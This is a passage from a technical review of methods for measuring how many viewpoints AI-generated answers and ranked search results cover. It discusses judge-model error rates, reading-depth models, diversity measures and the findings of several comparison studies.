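To estimate *h* and *f*, an evaluator needs a sample of answers labelled by people who haven't seen the judge's decisions. At least two people should label each answer, because how often they agree with each other shows how often one can reasonably expect a judge to agree with them.

The test's results depend on how the evaluator draws the sample. Mundada and colleagues balanced their sample between matches and non-matches, and up to 40% of their judge's matches may have been wrong. If a judge accepted 30% of all pairs and 40% of those matches were wrong, the measured coverage would be 0.30 when the true figure was 0.18.

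Overall agreement can also hide a failure on one viewpoint. A judge that was always right about V1 to V4 and wrong half the time about V5 would still be 90% accurate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections for each line of a scoring checklist as well as overall. In a coverage test, each viewpoint is one line of the checklist. The evaluator should also report these rates separately for each system, to catch the kind of reversal described above.

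Rare viewpoints need extra labels. If only 5% of answers mention V5, a random sample of 100 contains about five that do, which is too few to estimate how often the judge misses it. A judge is also most likely to misread rare viewpoints, since its training data probably contains fewer statements of them. Evaluators can check this by asking the judge model to list the viewpoints on a question, noting which viewpoints in the reference set it leaves out, and calculating its error rates on those separately.

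With both rates in hand, the evaluator can solve the formula for true coverage:

$$C = \frac{\text{scored coverage} - f}{h - f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty in both rates. If people find two false matches among 20 absent viewpoints, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 32%, and a score of 0.64 could correspond to a coverage from 0.47 to 0.64. With 20 false matches among 200, the range for coverage narrows to about 0.58 to 0.62. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites work in epidemiology showing that the corrected figure can have a larger average error than the raw one, so it seems best to publish both.

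The labelled answers should also resemble the answers the judge will score. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a report-writing task in which people did most of the scoring for reports of up to 2,000 characters, and a model scored those of up to 10,000. The organizers also ran the model on the short reports to compare its scores with people's. This is good practice, but it doesn't measure the model's accuracy on reports five times as long, where there are many more chances for a false match.

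### OvertonBench's automatic judge

Poole-Dayan and colleagues scored newer models with a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which predicts the rating from 1 to 5 that a particular participant would give a particular answer. The prompt that worked best included the participant's written view and their ratings of the other seven models' answers to the same question. The researchers ran each prediction three times and used the rounded average. To limit costs, they did this only for the 15 political questions.

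The judge was compared with two simple baselines. One predicts the average of the participant's seven other ratings, and the other copies the participant's rating of the most similar answer.

| Method | Average error, in rating points | Rank correlation with the real ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Average of the other seven ratings | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Rating of the most similar answer | 0.72 | 0.59 |

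Gemini's error is only 0.04 points smaller than that of the averaging baseline, which ignores the text of the answer. Most of Gemini's accuracy therefore seems to come from the person's ratings of other answers. In a pilot test on 250 ratings, its average error was 1.05 points when given only the person's written view and 0.59 when given only their other ratings. An evaluator who wrote a new question would have no such ratings to provide.

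The main result is a rank correlation of 0.88 between judge and human scores. The researchers replaced one model's human ratings with predictions, recalculated the ranking of all eight models, and repeated this for each model. The correlation is bound to be high because seven of the eight models keep their human scores in every round. Putting the eighth model at a random rank would give an average correlation of 0.84.

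A stricter test is to rank all eight models by their predicted scores and compare that order with the human one. The published scores give a correlation of only 0.26. Much of the mismatch comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people placed seventh with 0.226 and the judge placed first with 0.329. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68. The human scores are close together, so neither correlation is precise, but they don't support replacing people with this judge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest using it as a first filter and having people rate the finalists. The judge's top four models included three of the human top four, compared with two expected by chance.

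They also checked whether the judge was less accurate for some groups of people. They found no significant difference by sex or ethnicity, and a significant but very small one by political party. This is reassuring about large groups, but each party contains many viewpoints, and errors on a rare one might barely change the party's average.

### Good rankings, poor single scores

Other judges have matched human rankings of systems more closely. In *Conversational Gold* (2025), a study of conversational search, the system ranking from a GPT-4o matcher had a correlation of 0.943 with the ranking from human matching. A matcher based on DeBERTa, a smaller and older model, reached 0.829. A ranking of six systems would give these figures if GPT-4o swapped one adjacent pair and DeBERTa swapped three.

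A judge that ranks systems correctly can still be unreliable on a single answer, because random errors cancel out over many questions. Suppose a judge mislabels 20% of viewpoints at random, equally in both directions. For one answer scored against eight viewpoints, the typical error in coverage would be about 0.14, but averaged over 60 questions it would be about 0.02. An error that affects every system equally also leaves the ranking unchanged, even if the scores are very wrong.

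*The Great Nugget Recall* found this pattern in tests of retrieval-augmented generation. Automatic and human scores agreed well on the overall ranking of systems. On individual topics, the average Kendall correlation was 0.49 when the whole process was automatic and 0.66 when people had edited the list of required facts. A value of 0.49 means the two methods disagree on about a quarter of the pairs of systems for a typical topic. The paper calls its framework inadequate for debugging individual answers. The same caution applies to viewpoints. A judge might reliably show that one system covers more than another, but someone who wants to know whether a particular answer left out V4 should read that answer.

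### A dispute over the prompt

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) object that OvertonBench's judge prompt favors one-sided answers. The prompt has the judge rate how far a whole response represents one person's view, so an answer that takes that person's side can score higher than one that sets out several positions. Fu, Son and Bogunovic trained models to give several perspectives in one answer, so they had an interest in how such answers are scored.

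In their reworded prompt, they ask the judge whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view, and tell it not to penalize a response automatically for including others. A score of 4, the cut-off for coverage, requires a clear matching perspective that is "sufficiently prominent". A matching perspective that is diluted or buried gets a 3.

The even-handed zoo answer could get 3s from every viewpoint's supporters, which would give it a coverage of 0. Under the reworded question, it might get 4s and a coverage of 1. It would then score higher than the answer that argues only for V1, which scores 0.2 under either wording.

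The new prompt would be a correction if it predicted people's ratings better than the old one. But participants were asked how far the response represented their perspective. If they prefer one-sided answers, an accurate judge should reproduce that preference rather than ignore it. Any bias would come from the question participants were asked, and rewording the judge's prompt can't remove it from their ratings.

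The reworded prompt is therefore a different measure, close to text matching with a minimum level of prominence. Fu and colleagues describe it as an adjusted setting, not a replacement. They also changed the judge to Gemini 2.5 Flash and left out the participants' other ratings, which had provided most of the original judge's accuracy. In their version, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 when told to consider several perspectives. This score isn't comparable with the human-rated scores of 0.35 to 0.42 for earlier models, although the numbers are close.

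The reworded question seems better for a reader who wants to learn what the arguments are. It still needs its own human check, in which people who hold each view say whether the answer states that view fairly.

The human data weakly support the objection. Across seven models, those that raters in a separate study saw as more politically slanted tended to have higher coverage in OvertonBench, with a correlation of 0.41, but with so few models that could easily be chance. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that neutral-sounding answers can be generic and leave out minority views.

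### Counting, matching and judging the overall stance

*PerSpectra* tests three skills that a judge needs, each with a separate task. It uses 762 short opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, each of which GPT-4o rewrote as five Reddit-style passages of about 100 words. The researchers gave 12 models 500 examples of each task. In *opinion counting*, the model counts the distinct opinions in several rewritten passages joined together. In *opinion matching*, it picks the original opinion behind one passage. In the *polarity check*, it decides whether a mixture of passages is mostly for or against.

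| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Counting opinions exactly | 36.2% (QwQ-32B) | 44.0% |
| Matching a passage to its opinion | 85.4% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) | 90.6% |
| Matching it to an opinion on the correct side | 95.0% (same model) | 94.3% |
| Deciding the overall polarity | 76.4% (GPT-4o) | 85.6% |

On the 47 examples that all 12 models got wrong, the models usually counted too many opinions, with 71.5% of their replies too high and 24.6% too low. These were the hardest examples, so the percentages may not hold for other errors. In one example, eight passages expressed only four opinions, with four of them making the same point about schools enforcing conformity. People also gave the exact count less than half the time, which suggests that the boundaries between opinions are often unclear.

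Overcounting matters most when an evaluator asks a judge how many viewpoints an answer contains. Matching against a fixed reference set is safer, but the judge may pick the wrong viewpoint from the set. Models usually identified the correct side but confused similar opinions on that side, such as that trophy hunting helps conservation and that it benefits local communities. A judge that makes this mistake would confuse V1 with V2 more often than V1 with V3.

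The models in *PerSpectra* are well behind those available in late 2026, so a current judge may do better. Accuracy also depends on the set-up. When Fu and colleagues tested small models as matchers, Qwen3-8B identified every match correctly in 94.5% of cases that had at least as many reference views as candidate views. In another test, with three reference views and three to five candidates, it did so in only 60% of cases. It did no better with three candidates than with five, so the extra candidates don't explain the drop. An evaluator should therefore test a judge with the same prompt and the same size of reference set as the real evaluation.

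### Planting changes in an answer

Some faults in a scoring model are easier to find by editing an answer and scoring it again, because the evaluator knows whether and how the score should change. The table shows this test on the zoo answer.

| Sign of a failing judge | Test | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise with length alone | Add a paragraph on opening dates and ticket prices | No viewpoint label changes |
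| The judge matches the topic and ignores the viewpoint | Delete everything about V3 | Only V3 disappears, and coverage falls from 0.60 to 0.40 |
| The judge counts paraphrases as new viewpoints | Restate V1 in three different ways | The number of viewpoints stays the same |
| The judge misreads concessions | Reverse which side a sentence concedes and which it defends | The labels for the two sides swap |
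| The judge favors its own model family | Score human-labelled answers with judges from different companies | Each judge's errors are similar for every family |

Longer answers often contain more viewpoints, so a correlation between length and coverage isn't necessarily a fault. Adding empty text to an answer tests whether the judge rewards length itself. This test matters most if a developer uses the judge's scores in training. In one of Fu and colleagues' runs, which rewarded coverage but not distinct perspectives, answers kept getting longer.

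To test how a model handles concessions, the evaluator can write a pair of sentences such as "Although some argue that captivity is cruel, zoos save species" and "Although zoos save species, captivity is cruel". Both mention V1 and V3 but defend opposite sides. *PerSpectra* found that 20 of the 34 polarity examples that every model got wrong granted one side's point before arguing for the other. That doesn't prove concessions caused the errors, because concessions may be just as common in the examples that models got right.

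Older entailment models, which are trained only to decide whether one text follows from another, need particular care. Poole-Dayan's team tried them early in the OvertonBench project but dropped them because they failed on long texts and on sentences with several claims.

A judge may score models from its own family higher because their answers are better, so an evaluator should test for favoritism by comparing each judge's scores with human scores. OvertonBench's Gemini judge scored Gemma 3, also from Google, 0.01 above its human score, and the other seven models 0.02 below theirs on average. That difference is much smaller than the 0.10 by which it overrated Claude. The same judge gave Gemini 3 Pro the lowest score of all eleven models, but that score could still be too high, because nobody collected human ratings for Gemini 3 Pro.

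## Putting a list and an answer on the same scale

Even a judge that made no mistakes couldn't settle whether the zoo list or the zoo answer is more diverse, because that depends on *reading depth*, which is how far a reader gets into a list or an answer. The answer's coverage is 0.6. The list's coverage is 0.4 after three pages, 0.6 after five, and 0.8 only if someone reads all ten.

### Averaging over readers

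People don't all stop at the same page. A simple model assumes that everyone reads the first result and then goes on to each further result with probability *p*. A reader finds a viewpoint by reaching the first page that expresses it. If that page is at rank *r<sub>i</sub>* for viewpoint *i*, the reader gets there with probability *p* to the power *r<sub>i</sub>* − 1. With *n* viewpoints in the reference set, the expected coverage is

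$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p^{\,r_i-1}$$

V1 to V4 first appear at ranks 1, 3, 5 and 8, and V5 adds nothing because no page expresses it. The zoo list's expected coverage is therefore (1 + *p*² + *p*⁴ + *p*⁷)/5. At *p* = 0.8, that is (1 + 0.64 + 0.41 + 0.21)/5, or 0.45.

| Probability of going on | Average results read, out of ten | Expected coverage of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
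| 0.907 | 6.7 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.80 |

The list matches the answer when *p* is about 0.907, which means people read 6.7 results on average. Someone who always read five results would do as well. The average has to be higher when depth varies because people who stop after the first result or two miss a lot, while people who continue past the fifth gain only V4.

Equal averages also hide differences between readers. At the break-even point, half of readers reach V4 and so see more viewpoints than the answer contains. About 17% see the same number, and about a third see fewer.

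The order of the pages matters too. If the same ten pages began with V1, V2, V3 and V4, the list would match the answer at an average of 4.6 results.

### Reading part of an answer

These figures hold only if people read the whole answer. Suppose it presents V1, V2 and V3 in that order, in 120, 60 and 40 words. Someone who stops after 180 words misses V3, so coverage falls to 0.4. If readers continue from each viewpoint to the next with probability *q*, the answer's expected coverage is (1 + *q* + *q*²)/5. At *q* = 0.9 this is 0.54, and the list matches it at 5.8 results instead of 6.7.

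Gienapp, Scells and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*, proposed a more general model of how people read generated text. It assumes that people read statements in order, pay less attention as they go, and stop once they have what they need. In a ranked list, people may also stop because opening and judging more pages is too much effort. Gienapp and colleagues think effort matters much less in a short answer, where people mostly stop because they are satisfied or have decided the answer is no good.

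Their general formula for scoring an answer of *k* statements is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} g(d_i)\sum_{j=i}^{k} p(j)$$

Here *g(d<sub>i</sub>)* is the value of statement *i*, and *p(j)* is the probability that the reader stops right after statement *j*. The inner sum is the probability that the reader reaches statement *i*. If a statement has a value of 1/*n* when it introduces a new viewpoint and 0 otherwise, the total is the answer's expected coverage. An evaluator can score a list of search results with the same formula, treating each result as a statement and changing only the stopping probabilities.

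Those probabilities are the weak point, because Gienapp and colleagues had no studies of people reading generated answers and took their assumptions from research on reading documents. They also left open whether the logarithmic discount used for ranked lists suits generated answers.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to estimate where 59 crowd workers looked while reading answers from language models. On average, the early part of an answer got the most attention. Workers reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over them, but moved through long ones slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning. Reading patterns varied widely from person to person, and some people barely read the answer at all.

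The study probably overstates how much people read, because the researchers paid participants, required them to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, and screened out careless ones based on how much of the text they had looked at. It is reasonable to assume that many people read a 250-word answer to the end, but less so for an answer several times as long.

### How far people get down a list

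Few people seem to get close to 6.7 results in everyday searching. Even with the AI Overview hidden, Agarwal and Sen's volunteers opened less than one outside page per search on average. A person who opens only the top zoo page gets a coverage of 0.2. Chapekis and colleagues found that people ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after they allowed for query wording and each person's habits, although ending a session doesn't show that someone had found what they wanted.

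People read more when they have a reason to. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked people to research a political question and then write a short essay about it. Participants who used conventional search ran an average of 3.15 queries and opened an average of 7.8 pages that took a side, about 2.5 per query. If readers open an average of 2.5 results, the zoo list's expected coverage is 0.30, half the answer's. The participants' coverage over a whole session would probably be higher, because different queries return different pages.

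How far down the results a person goes can also depend on what they already believe. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* reports an experiment on health searches in which one group had a negative confirmation bias. Compared with a neutral group, people in that group with low scores for online health literacy clicked on results nearer the top and viewed fewer pages that contradicted their beliefs. Those with high scores clicked on results lower down and viewed more such pages. Using a single value of *p* for everyone would hide this difference and overstate coverage for the people least likely to come across an opposing view.

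### Snippets, full pages and word budgets

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as reading a result. The labels in the zoo example describe whole pages, but someone who sees only titles and snippets may not be able to tell that the eighth page argues for turning zoos into sanctuaries. A full page can also contain more than one viewpoint. If the top result were an encyclopedia article that explained V1, V3 and V5, coverage would be 0.6 after one page.

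In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) scored titles and snippets because people rarely click on results. They found that full pages captured more concepts but also added material that was less relevant. For ordinary searches, the click data support scoring snippets, perhaps with one full page. A snippet should then meet the same threshold as an answer.

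When a list and an answer are compared at the same number of words, the result depends on which words the evaluator takes from the list. If the ten zoo pages had 1,000 words each, a reader who stopped after 250 words, the length of the answer, would read only a quarter of the first page, and coverage would be at most 0.2. Ten 25-word snippets also total 250 words, and coverage would be 0.8 if each snippet conveyed its page's viewpoint.

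Another option is to match the length of one answer to that of one web page. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) limited each model response to 2,100 tokens, roughly the median length of the web pages in its comparison. This is sensible for measuring how varied a model's output is, but few people would read several responses of that length on one question.

The number of lists and answers being compared should also match. Pooled answers overstate the range of viewpoints one person reads, so an evaluator should compare a single list's score with the average score of single answers, and compare pooled answers only with pooled lists from an equal number of searches.

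### How evenly viewpoints share the space

Coverage doesn't measure emphasis, but the *effective number of viewpoints* does. It is the exponential of the entropy of the viewpoints' shares of the text or exposure:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i\right)$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the share of viewpoint *i*. If four viewpoints have equal shares, *D* is 4. If one of them takes up nearly all the space, *D* is close to 1. Wright and colleagues, who apply the measure to claims, chose it over plain entropy partly because its values are easy to compare. A system with a *D* of 4 is effectively twice as diverse as one with a *D* of 2.

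For the zoo list, the shares of exposure are 53%, 25%, 15% and 7%, which gives an effective number of about 3.2. For the answer, V1, V2 and V3 account for 55%, 27% and 18% of the text that matches the reference set, which gives about 2.7. Both numbers are below the plain counts of four and three because V1 has more than half of the total in each format.

The gap depends on which text the evaluator counts and how many results the reader looks at. If the evaluator counted the 30 words on the unlisted view, the answer's effective number would rise to 3.5 and exceed the list's. Unsupported views would then improve the score, so it should count only matched text. For someone who reads only the first five results, the list's effective number is 2.3. At that depth, the list and the answer have equal coverage, but the answer divides its space more evenly.

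The effective number also doesn't depend on which viewpoints are present. An answer split equally between V1 and V2 has a *D* of 2, and so does one split equally between V1 and V3, although only the second contains any criticism of zoos. The effective number should therefore supplement coverage.

A large field experiment shows how much such a result can depend on assuming that people read the answer. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed searches by 37,561 readers of *The Washington Post* in October and November 2024. One group saw ordinary search results, and the other also saw a generated answer above them. The answer raised the average effective number of topics per reader from 4.58 to 5.55.

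This calculation counts every displayed answer as consumed, whether or not anyone read it. When the researchers counted only the articles that people opened, the two groups did not differ significantly in how concentrated each person's reading was. The calculation also uses topics, which are aspects of a subject rather than viewpoints on it. The researchers inferred an answer's topics from the articles it cited, not from its text, so a topic could count even if the answer barely mentioned it.

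### Comparing equally complete samples

When an evaluator pools claims from many pages or answers, the effective number also depends on the size of the sample, because a larger sample includes more rare claims. Even when the evaluator takes the same number of claims from each system, the comparison can understate a varied system's lead, because a hundred claims might include nearly everything a repetitive system produces but only a fraction of what a varied one does.

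Wright and colleagues use a solution from ecology, which is to compare samples that are equally complete. A sample's completeness is the probability that the next claim from the same source would repeat a meaning already in the sample. (Ecologists call this coverage, but it has nothing to do with coverage of a reference set.) If *n* claims include *f*₁ meanings that appear once and *f*₂ that appear twice, the estimate is

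$$\text{completeness} = 1-\frac{f_1}{n}\cdot\frac{(n-1)f_1}{(n-1)f_1+2f_2}$$

Suppose 100 claims about zoos from web pages include 20 meanings that appear once and ten that appear twice. Another 100 claims, from repeated answers, include five meanings that appear once and five that appear twice. The web sample is about 80% complete and the answer sample about 95%. In *coverage-based rarefaction*, the evaluator removes claims at random from the answer sample until it is also about 80% complete, then calculates the effective number for both samples.

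Rarefaction is most useful for claims, which can have a long tail of rare meanings. With a reference set of only five viewpoints, a large sample soon contains all the viewpoints a system produces, so the correction makes little difference. Rarefaction also doesn't help compare one list with one answer, because it measures what a system produces over many requests.

### Follow-up questions

All these scores apply only if the search ends with the first answer. If a fifth of readers asked what other arguments there were, and the reply added V4 and V5, average coverage would rise from 0.60 to 0.68. If they instead asked for more about breeding programmes, it would stay at 0.60. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator should also allow a second query for the list.

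In the *Washington Post* experiment, readers who got generated answers searched 29% more often. The share of searches followed by another search, without opening an article, was 11 points higher. But people who use separate assistants such as ChatGPT often look at nothing else in a session. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, linked assistant use, searches and page visits for a panel in the United States and Britain. On average, 34.1% of a person's assistant sessions included no search or visit to another site. The comparable figure for the same people's search sessions was 19.5%.

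People may choose assistants for tasks that need no other pages, so the difference doesn't show that assistants stop people from reading further. The panel also didn't record use of the assistants' phone apps. In another 18.3% of assistant sessions, people visited other sites only before they used the assistant, so some had probably already read other sources on the question.

### The effect of the question

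Follow-up questions add viewpoints only if people ask about something other than their own side. Sharma and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 115 participants to conventional search, a chatbot built on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. The topics were universal health care, student debt, and federal funding for sanctuary cities. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it, and nine were neutral.

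The researchers labelled each query by whether it favored the person's existing opinion, then subtracted the share of queries against that opinion from the share in favor. The difference was 1.5 percentage points with conventional search, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot and links. Phrasing may explain part of the gap between conventional search and the chatbot. The keywords "sanctuary cities" are neutral, but a full sentence often favors one side, as when one participant asked a chatbot for "the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities".

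The one-sided questions did not lead to more one-sided essays. Essays leaned towards the writer's original opinion by about 35 points in all three groups, and attitudes hardly changed. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's answers were balanced enough to make up for the questions. The groups did differ when people later rated two new articles, one for each side. After conventional search, people agreed with the article on their own side 0.8 points more than with the other, on a five-point scale. After using a chatbot, the gap was 1.8 or 1.9 points.

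A further experiment included 223 people, counting the 75 who had already used the neutral chatbot. Some participants got a chatbot biased towards or against their opinion. The results below combine the versions with and without links.

| Chatbot | Lean of queries towards own opinion | Lean of essays towards own opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the person | 42.9 points | 51.7 points |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | 34.8 points |
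| Disagrees with the person | 12.3 points | 15.6 points |

People asked far more one-sided questions when the chatbot agreed with them, but they didn't rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral one. The chatbot that disagreed with them had little effect on their questions, although their essays were more balanced. An evaluator therefore can't score the first answer and assume every reader asks the same next question, because a biased answer can lead to questions that bring out more of the same side.

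Later studies give partial support. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people learning about nutrition tended to ask ChatGPT for specific information relevant to themselves, while those using Google started with broader queries. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) found that chat made people's searches narrower in a catalogue of live events. But a narrow question need not be one-sided, and neither study tested whether people look for opposing views. The *Washington Post* experiment found an increase in breadth, perhaps because the generated answer supplemented the list instead of replacing it.

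One-sided questions also affect ranked lists. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the *narrow search effect*, people's beliefs influence the words they search for, and the results then tend to support those beliefs. When 768 people wrote a search term for each of six topics, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. The lean correlated only weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24).

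The link from search terms to beliefs was stronger. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned phrase, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. In a test about caffeine, everyone saw the same balanced results, but some thought one phrase had produced them and some thought the other had. Their beliefs no longer differed, so the pages had caused the earlier difference rather than the wording of the phrase.

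Answers from ChatGPT 3.5 had a similar effect. The difference was about 0.5 standard deviations for gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, compared with 0.54, 0.29 and 1.39 for Google, so neither format was consistently more sensitive to the question. The ChatGPT answers acknowledged the opposing view, but often only in a caveat at the end. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky concludes that such a caveat isn't enough, which is a further reason to set a threshold for coverage.

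A second search didn't correct the problem. Leung and Urminsky asked half of 130 people to run a second search of their own. Those people's final beliefs were no less closely tied to their initial ones than the beliefs of people who searched once. The sample is small, but the result gives no reason to assume that a second query adds the missing viewpoint.

Changing what the system returned worked better. In a study by Leung and Urminsky, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities and received an answer of up to about 250 words. Some got the most relevant answer, and others got one that covered several perspectives. Those who got the broader answer ended up with more positive beliefs about ageing, by 0.58 points on the rating scale, and found it just as useful and relevant. The study measured beliefs rather than coverage, but it suggests that a short answer can be broad without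 seeming less helpful.

An evaluator should therefore test both formats with neutral questions and with questions slanted each way, then weight the scores by how often people ask each kind. About a quarter of the queries in Sharma and colleagues' first experiment were slanted. With that mix, if the zoo answer's coverage were 0.6 for a neutral question and 0.4 for a slanted one, its average would be 0.55. The list's scores need their own weights, because people may ask a chatbot a slanted question but type neutral keywords into a search engine.

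## What direct comparisons have found

In large comparisons of ranked lists and generated answers, researchers have counted concepts, claims and mentions of political parties, or measured how far apart sentences are in meaning. They have not yet scored either format against a reference set of viewpoints. Two of the largest studies seem to disagree. One found that a single generated answer covers about as many concepts as a page of search results, while the other found a wider range of claims on web pages than in any model's answers.

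### Concepts on one page of results

Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries in September 2025. More than half came from people who had used Bing or ChatGPT, and the rest covered politics, science, shopping and one day's trending searches. The researchers compared Google's first ten results with five generative systems: AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and two versions of GPT-4o. One version of GPT-4o always searched the web, and the other could answer without searching.

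For each query, a language model listed the concepts in all the systems' outputs, and a second model checked which of them each output contained. The researchers scored the ranked search results on their titles and snippets. The search results had an average coverage of 0.78, and the generative systems ranged from 0.71 for GPT-4o with optional search to 0.78 for Gemini. The first five search results provided most of the ranked list's coverage. These averages include only queries that produced an AI Overview, about 81% of the total.

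GPT-4o with optional search averaged less than one web page per query, compared with nine for AI Overviews and 14 for Sonar, so reading more pages seems to have added few concepts to answers on ordinary queries. On trending queries, however, GPT-4o with optional search had 51% coverage, compared with 67% for the list, and when asked how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died, it replied that he was alive. Answer length may explain some of the remaining differences, since Gemini wrote the longest answers (2,284 characters on average) and GPT-4o with optional search wrote the shortest (939).

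On a typical query, the concepts in a generated answer overlapped with those in the list by only 60% to 68%, even though coverage was equal. The reference set of concepts was pooled from the systems' own output, so it omits anything that all the systems missed.

A concept is also closer to an aspect of a topic than to a viewpoint on it. "Conservation" would count as present both in an answer that defends zoos for saving species and in one that denies that they do. A coverage of 0.78 is therefore weak evidence of how many sides of a dispute a reader would meet.

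On the tenth of queries where the systems' outputs had least in common, the list's median coverage was 67%, compared with 55% for AI Overviews and 48% for GPT-4o with optional search. Many of these queries were incomplete or ambiguous, such as "when did Queen Elizabeth" or "what is an example of inequality?" A generated answer tends to address one interpretation of such a query, while ten pages can cover different ones.

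Some of that advantage probably comes from the method. The list supplied about ten of the 15 or so texts the model drew its concepts from. When the texts have little in common, most concepts come from a single text, and that text is more likely to be a search result than an answer. The list also sometimes misses a possible meaning of the query. For "who is john malone at cc", both versions of GPT-4o described a professor, while the list and the other systems described a billionaire businessman.

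### Claims across many pages and many answers

Wright and colleagues wanted to know how many different claims people could find about a topic if they read widely or prompted a model in many ways. They tested 27 models, released between late 2022 and August 2025, on 155 topics. Each model responded to 200 prompts per topic, such as a request for an essay, with and without retrieved text. The 1.7 million responses contained 70 million claims. Software put two claims in the same group if each entailed the other, and the researchers calculated the effective number of distinct claims for each topic.

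For comparison, the researchers searched Google for each topic with no added words ("democracy", for instance) and collected the full text of up to 40 pages. The web pages had an effective number of 3,110 claims per topic on average, 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model.

Wright and colleagues call this a lower bound. They trimmed the models' samples until all were equally complete, but the web sample was usually less complete than any of them, so the comparison probably still understates the variety on the web. Grouping errors may have had the opposite effect. By a judge model's estimate, about 14% of the claims that the software left ungrouped belonged in an existing group. Forty pages by different writers are likely to contain more wordings of the same claim than one model's answers, so these errors may have inflated the web count more than the models' counts.

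| Comparison | Estimated difference in the effective number of claims |
|---|---|
| Retrieval, compared with answering from memory | +656 |
| Web pages, compared with answering from memory | +2,171 |
| Small models, compared with medium ones | +219 |
| Large models, compared with medium ones | −186 |

Models that answered from memory averaged about 940, so retrieval raised diversity by roughly 70%. The retrieved text came from the top 20 results of the same Google searches. When the researchers grouped the topics by country, retrieval raised diversity most for the groups whose search results were most varied (a correlation of 0.73 across 13 groups). Retrieving 20 similar pages should therefore add little diversity.

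The result for size is surprising because larger models contain more knowledge. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models also memorize more, which makes them more likely to give the same standard account however someone words the request. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, so GPT-5's first place neither supports nor contradicts this.

Diversity rose from one generation to the next in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5's effective number was more than five times that of GPT-4o, released a year earlier. At that rate, the one-fifth gap between the formats could close quickly, and the study includes no models from 2026. The gap is therefore better evidence about 2025 models than about a lasting difference between the formats.

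The gap is also mostly in facts. Of the 155 topics, 125 were people and events associated with particular countries, such as Sputnik 1 and the South African cricketer Crizelda Brits. The other 30 were general topics, some of them disputed, such as universal basic income and same-sex marriage. The measure gives an additional date the same weight as an additional argument on every topic.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

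Both results can be true, because the studies compared different things.

| | Kirsten and colleagues | Wright and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Concepts | Claims |
| Text from the web | Titles and snippets of ten results | Full text of up to 40 pages |
| Text from each model | One answer | 200 answers |
| Web score | 0.78 | 3,110 |
| Model scores | 0.71 to 0.78 | 2,621 for the best |

Suppose the first ten search results about zoos contained viewpoints V1, V2 and V3, the next 30 added V4 and V5, and a model gave V1, V2 and V3 in every answer. Comparing the first ten results with one answer would give a coverage of 0.6 for both. Comparing all 40 results with 200 answers would give 1.0 for the search results and 0.6 for the model.

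A small test by Kirsten and colleagues suggests that measured coverage depends heavily on whether snippets or full pages are used. For 60 queries, they added the full text of the pages in the list, which averaged about 27,000 characters each. Together, the pages covered 95% of the concepts, compared with 50% to 67% for the generative systems. The systems scored lower than in the main study at least partly because the pages added concepts to the pool. About 21% of all concepts appeared only in the pages, and some had little to do with the question, such as "Cold War Context" and "Future Gaming Trends" for a query about when Tetris was created.

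For someone who reads only the results page, then, the list and the answer offered a similar range of concepts. Someone who opened the pages would find much more, some of it irrelevant. The comparison by Wright and colleagues doesn't match what anyone would actually read, because forty pages of average length come to about 510,000 tokens and 200 answers to as many as 420,000, and either would take about a day of non-stop reading.

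A third comparison favors the list even though it uses only snippets. Aral and colleagues measured the variety of AI Overviews and first pages of results for 11,372 queries, which they ran from up to 243 countries. They converted each sentence or bullet point of an overview, and each snippet in a list, into an *embedding*, a series of numbers that represents its meaning. For *n* pieces of text with embeddings *e*₁ to *e<sub>n</sub>*, variety is the average distance between pairs:

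$$\text{variety} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

Overviews had less variety than lists in every category of query. The gap could be due to style, since a single system writes the whole overview, while ten different people may have written the snippets. To test this, the researchers had a model paraphrase a quarter of the material from both formats, and the gap got larger. It also remained when they switched to a newer embedding model.

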